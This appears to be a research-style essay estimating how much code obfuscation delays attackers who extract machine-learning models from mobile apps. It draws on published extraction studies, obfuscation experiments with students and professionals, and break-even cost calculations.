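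The 92.5 per cent figure is weak support for these claims because it includes apps where only a library was obfuscated. Some developers use ProGuard for reasons other than protecting their code. Of 101 who explained their choice to Wermke and colleagues, 63 wanted to protect their intellectual property, but 18 needed the optimisation and 14 used ProGuard only because it came with Android Studio and was easy to use.

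A better argument for renaming is that it makes the app smaller and has few drawbacks beyond the time spent on keep rules and testing, so a developer can justify it even if it delays an attacker only slightly. Virtualizing a loader is harder to justify without evidence that it delays attackers long enough to matter, and the number of apps that use obfuscation isn't evidence of that.

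## How much time obfuscation costs an attacker

Some researchers have timed their own attacks on real apps, and others have had students or professionals attack protected programs. None of them timed the search for a model-loading call separately, so any estimate for the card scanner has to combine several kinds of evidence.

### Extracting models from memory

ModelXtractor captures models from memory automatically, but using it still takes a good deal of manual work. Sun and colleagues had to register an account if an app required one and go through the app's screens until it loaded its model. They then had to find where the model began in the captured data, cut off the rest and check the result with a decoder.

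For some camera apps, which loaded their models by default and needed no registration, the whole process took less than an hour. For some loan apps it could take hours, because they required phone numbers and bank accounts. The longest delays Sun and colleagues describe were therefore caused by registration, not the code.

The researchers allowed two hours for each of the 82 apps they analysed. If they had used all of that time, they would have spent 164 hours to get 18 models, or about nine hours per model. Nine hours is a fairer estimate than two because it includes time spent on failed attempts. It is still rough, because it is based on the time allowed rather than the time spent, and the researchers prioritised apps whose models looked easy to extract. They also didn't compare obfuscated apps with unobfuscated ones, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the time was due to obfuscation.

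Nayan and colleagues later had less success with the same tool, ModelXtractor. They collected about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards and found some 3,000 different models in them. Only 27 of the models were encrypted and in a format that ModelXtractor handles. They picked 10 of these at random and obtained no complete and useful models. They couldn't instrument some of the apps and couldn't trigger the machine-learning feature in others, often because they lacked a foreign phone number or a local bank account.

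The failure of all ten attempts may be compatible with the earlier study's 18 successes in 29, because those 29 apps were only the ones in which Sun and colleagues had managed to trigger the feature. They extracted models from 22 per cent of all 82 apps, and at that rate ten attempts in a row would fail about 8 per cent of the time. Nayan and colleagues don't list obfuscated code among their reasons for failure, although deliberate checks against instrumentation could explain some of the apps they couldn't instrument.

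### Generating scripts for model reuse

DeMistify needs far less time per app. Ren and colleagues report that it took an average of 8.42 seconds to check whether an app used machine learning, with 50 apps running in parallel, and 63.27 seconds to generate a script that reuses the model. These figures cover only computer time, not the time spent checking by hand that each script gave the right result.

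The researchers spent much more human time choosing the apps. One person spent about five minutes looking through each of the 2,207 candidates and another two minutes installing and running it, for a total of about 257 hours, or more than six working weeks. That is about 12 minutes for each of the 1,250 apps that DeMistify successfully reused. An attacker who has already chosen an app can skip this screening, which was meant to assemble a clean set of test apps. Someone who wanted to reuse models from many apps would probably have to do something similar.

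Building DeMistify was also a large part of the work. The tool consists of about 6,500 lines of Java and 700 of Python, and its classifier needed thousands of hand-labelled strings. Ren and colleagues have published it, so later attackers don't have to repeat most of this work.

Ren and colleagues don't give separate times for renamed apps. Renaming may have slowed the tool, but even doubling the time needed to generate a script would have delayed the attacker by only about a minute.

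### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before they reached iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a model that turns a picture into a short code, so that near-identical pictures get the same code. About two weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar wrote on Reddit that the model was already in iOS 14.3, hidden behind obfuscated class names. Ygvar had exported it to ONNX, an open model format, and rebuilt the whole algorithm in Python.

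Other people soon used the exported copy to produce pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple told the news site Motherboard that the copy was a generic version, not the one it planned to use for the photo checks.

If Ygvar began after Apple's announcement, the work took no more than two weeks, but the number of hours is unknown. The case also shows how much renaming protects a model that has few other defences. According to Ygvar's published instructions, the network description was in Core ML's usual text format and had only been compressed. Once Ygvar had found the files, the obfuscated class names gave the model no further protection.

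### Students attacking Java programs

To measure how much effort obfuscation adds for an attacker, researchers have to give people the same task on clear and obfuscated code. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, did this with 74 students from four universities. They knew of no earlier published study that had measured how long an attacker needs to understand and change obfuscated code.

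The students attacked two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat program. They received the decompiled code of each program, a development environment with a debugger, and a working server to connect to. Each student took part in two two-hour sessions, with a different program and a different kind of protection in each.

Every program came with four tasks. In the racing game, the students first had to find the width of the entrance to the refuelling area and the lines of code that counted completed laps. They then had to change the game so that a car could cut across the central island and its fuel never ran down. Ceccato and colleagues marked the two comprehension tasks by hand and used automatic tests to judge the two changes.

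One study tested identifier renaming and opaque predicates, which are conditions that always give the same result but are hard to work out from the code. The researchers filled the branches that never run with faulty copies of the real code, which increased the code of a racing game from 1,215 lines to 3,783.

| Students | Versions compared | Comprehension tasks | Change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
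| 10 master's | Clear and renamed | No significant difference | Odds of success about 7 times higher on clear code |
| 22 PhD | Clear and renamed | No significant difference | Odds of success about 4 times higher on clear code |
| 16 master's | Clear and opaque predicates | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 13 master's | Renamed and opaque predicates | No significant difference | No significant difference |
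| 13 bachelor's | Renamed and opaque predicates | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so dividing the odds by seven reduces the success rate by less than a factor of seven. Suppose that 80 per cent of students could change the clear program, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If renaming divided the odds by seven, 36 per cent would succeed, and if it divided them by four, 50 per cent would. That would still be a large effect for a technique that requires almost nothing from the developer.

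The experiments were small, however. Each student tried to change each version up to twice, and the statistical test treats these attempts as independent, so a few very good or very weak students could have influenced the result more than the test allows for.

The evidence on opaque predicates is even less certain, because an experiment with 16 students could easily miss a moderate effect. In the two direct comparisons, opaque predicates and renaming did not differ significantly in how well they prevented correct answers. But after analysing efficiency as well as correctness, Ceccato and colleagues concluded that renaming, the simpler technique, did more to stop students from completing the attacks.

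The researchers had also made the opaque predicates easier to deal with than they might be in practice. Existing tools add such predicates to compiled Java code, but when the researchers tried this, decompilers failed on the result. They added the predicates to the source code so that the students would have something to read. A real attacker might first have to spend time getting the decompiler to work.

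Finding the code that counts laps is the task most like looking for a model-loading call. Renaming had no significant effect on this or the other comprehension tasks taken together, so the study provides no evidence that it delays such a search. But the students were searching programs of only 13 or 14 classes, while the apps on which Ren and colleagues tested DeMistify averaged about 14,300. A student could read most of the racing game within a session and recognise the lap counter by what it did. A whole shopping app is too large to read that way, so losing a name like `CardScanner` probably matters more there.

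It is also uncertain how well students represent real attackers. Ceccato and colleagues concede that many students may lack a hacker's skill, but argue that the best ones are not very different from many hackers.

### A sixfold reduction

In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017) tested VarMerge, a technique that obfuscates a program's data by combining several variables into one. A card scanner protected this way might store a picture's height and width in a single number and separate them only when it uses them.

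Viticchié and colleagues had students attack clear and obfuscated versions of two C programs. The obfuscation technique, VarMerge, made the attacks take significantly longer and cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth.

This measure is well suited to estimating how much time obfuscation adds, because it counts both slower successes and failures. However, it comes from one technique and two programs, and the students' tasks required them to understand the variables. An attacker who copies the card scanner's decrypted model from the device's memory doesn't need to know which variable holds the picture's height.

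### How professionals work

Professionals have more freedom than the students had, and may use it to avoid the obfuscated code. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) studied penetration testers, who attack software with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The testers worked for three companies in Aspire, a European research project on software protection.

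Ceccato and colleagues analysed the testers' three reports on attacks against protected industrial code. Seven people attached a total of 459 labels to what the testers described. From these labels the researchers identified four main activities: understanding the code, building an attack, choosing and customising tools, and defeating or working around protections.

Three reports are too few to estimate average attack times, but they suggest that the student experiments could overstate the delay, because the students received a fixed set of tools and had to change the obfuscated code itself. A professional who finds `loadModel` unreadable may stop reading it and record what it does instead. The obfuscation then delays him only by the time he spent before changing his approach.

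A follow-up study, *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2019), adds a public challenge of eight attack tasks. Because the attackers depended heavily on their tools, Ceccato and colleagues recommend that developers of protections target those tools directly and exploit the analyses that automatic techniques do badly.

Ren and colleagues examined 50 apps on which DeMistify failed. Six failed because a static analyser produced an incomplete call graph, and five because a tool ran out of time. They don't say that any developer caused these failures on purpose, but an obfuscator could try to cause them.

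When obfuscation delays an attacker only because a tool can't handle it, the delay can end suddenly. Once someone improves the tool, the protection stops working in every app that relies on it. An attacker who reads obfuscated functions by hand has to spend time again on each new app.

### Language models

Language models could shorten both jobs, since they can read code and help write tools. *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, the 2025 study in which Grok 2 matched the right arithmetic to the wrong conditions, tested seven commercial models on obfuscated machine code. It used the same three transformations as Wang and colleagues' comparison tests: bogus control flow, flattening and instruction substitution.

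Results for the seven models ranged from recovery without human help to complete failure. The models had the least difficulty with bogus control flow, more with flattening, and the most with instruction substitution. All seven failed when the code combined the three transformations. Some models also misread opaque predicates or made arithmetic mistakes.

Newer language models may do better, but even one that makes such errors could help an attacker look for the card scanner's model-loading call. The attacker can test each suggestion by recording the arguments of one function, so a wrong guess wastes a few minutes. Checking every condition in a rebuilt program takes much longer, so language models are likely to save more time in finding a loader than in fully reconstructing it.

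### When stealing a model pays

An attacker's hours only matter in relation to what he gains. If a successful attack takes *H* hours, including the time lost on failed attempts, an hour of work costs *w*, and the attacker can profit from the stolen model in *n* apps, his cost per app is

*c* = *H* *w* / *n*.

The theft pays if *c* is less than *V*, the value of the model per app. The attacker therefore breaks even at

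*H* = *n* *V* / *w*.

Sun and colleagues collected some prices that can be used as estimates of *V*. According to their 2021 paper, Face++, a supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked without contacting the company's servers. A licence that required contact with a server cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices. Theft is hard to notice under the offline licence, because the supplier can't see how many devices use the model.

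Sun and colleagues also estimated that an attacker saves $772,040 by stealing a model instead of developing one. Of this, $725,000 is a year's salary for five engineers, $9,000 pays for labelling 750,000 pictures, and $38,040 is for storage and computing. They admit that their financial estimates are subjective, and this one depends almost entirely on the assumed number of engineers. It is also too high for any model on sale, because an attacker who could have bought a licence saves only its price.

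The table assumes that the attacker uses the model in one app and that his time costs $100 an hour. That rate is invented, but it is not far above the roughly $73 an hour ($145,000 a year) that Sun and colleagues assumed for an engineer.

| What the attacker avoids paying for | Value | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for up to 10,000 devices | $10,000 | 100 hours |
| Offline licence for a year, lowest price | $50,000 | 500 hours |
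| Offline licence for a year, highest price | $200,000 | 2,000 hours |
| Developing the model | $772,040 | 7,720 hours |

At nine hours per model, an extraction costs about $900. If obfuscation made it six times slower, as VarMerge did for the students, it would cost about $5,500, a little over half the price of the cheapest licence. Obfuscation would have to make extraction about 55 times slower to make it as expensive as the cheapest offline licence. None of the experiments with students or professionals measured a slowdown close to that.

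These sums leave out several disadvantages of stealing a model. The attacker gets no updates or support and may have to work out what inputs the model needs. An established company also risks a lawsuit, which could easily cost more than the labour it saved, so the calculation applies to attackers who don't expect to be caught.

### Models that many apps share

Sun and colleagues extracted 18 models that appeared in 347 apps, an average of about 19 apps per model. At $100 an hour, their full 164-hour allowance would have cost $16,400, or $47 per affected app. At the same rate, an attacker could spend about 9,600 hours on a model used in that average number of apps before the cost per app reached $50,000.

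Dividing the attacker's time by the number of apps only makes sense if he gains something from each app. Someone who wants free face recognition for his own product needs one copy and saves one licence fee, however many other apps contain the model. But the most widely shared encrypted model in the study, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps, and a fraudster who learned to fool it might be able to fool the identity checks in all of them.

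The number of apps per model also varies widely around the average of 19. Among the 15 extracted models that Sun and colleagues list individually, two appeared in 77 apps each and three in just one app each.

Sharing a model between apps helps even an attacker who needs only one copy, because he can choose which app to attack. If one company obfuscates its app carefully and another ships the same model in a poorly protected app, he will take it from the second. The first company's obfuscation then protects its own code but does little to keep the model secret. That company has to rely on the model's supplier to demand the same protection from every customer.

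### A different build for every release

A developer can try to make the attacker repeat his work by obfuscating each release differently. Notes such as "the loader is method `a` of class `c`" then stop being useful after the next update. If the first attack takes *H* hours, each repeat takes *h* hours, and the developer publishes *r* releases a year, an attacker who needs every release pays

*C* = *w* (*H* + (*r* − 1) *h*).

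Suppose that the first attack takes 40 hours and the app has a new release every month. If the releases resemble each other, each repeat might take 4 hours, and the attacker would spend 84 hours a year, or $8,400 at $100 an hour. If the releases differed so much that he had to start again each time, he would spend 480 hours, or $48,000, which is close to the lowest price of an offline licence. These hours are invented, but they show that forcing an attacker to repeat his work can matter more than making the first attack difficult.

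Changing the names and rearranging the code in each release doesn't alter the model, so a copy of `card_digits.tflite` from January will still read cards in December. An attacker who needs only that copy spends 40 hours once, whatever changes in later releases. To make the attacker repeat the work, the developer has to improve the model often enough for the old copy to lose its value.

The other weakness is that attackers can automate the work. DeMistify could generate a new script for each release in about a minute, if it works on the app. An attacker using ModelXtractor's default strategy doesn't need new notes for each build either, because every build releases memory through the same function. Different builds therefore mainly delay attackers who work by hand or whose tools break when the code changes.

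Obfuscating each customer's app differently has the same limitation. The supplier of a shared model could give every customer a separate encryption key and separately obfuscated code, but a copy captured from one app would still match the model in the others. Training a separate model for each customer would help more. If a stolen copy were useful against only one app instead of 19, the break-even time at a value of $50,000 per app would fall from 9,600 hours to 500.

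The real reduction would be smaller, because pictures designed to fool one model often fool another, as they did in Ren and colleagues' face-analysis experiment. The supplier would also have to pay for the extra training.

Cheaper labour would weaken all of these defences. If a software agent could do the same work for $5 per hour of human labour it replaced, an attacker who started again with each of the 12 releases would spend $2,400 a year instead of $48,000.
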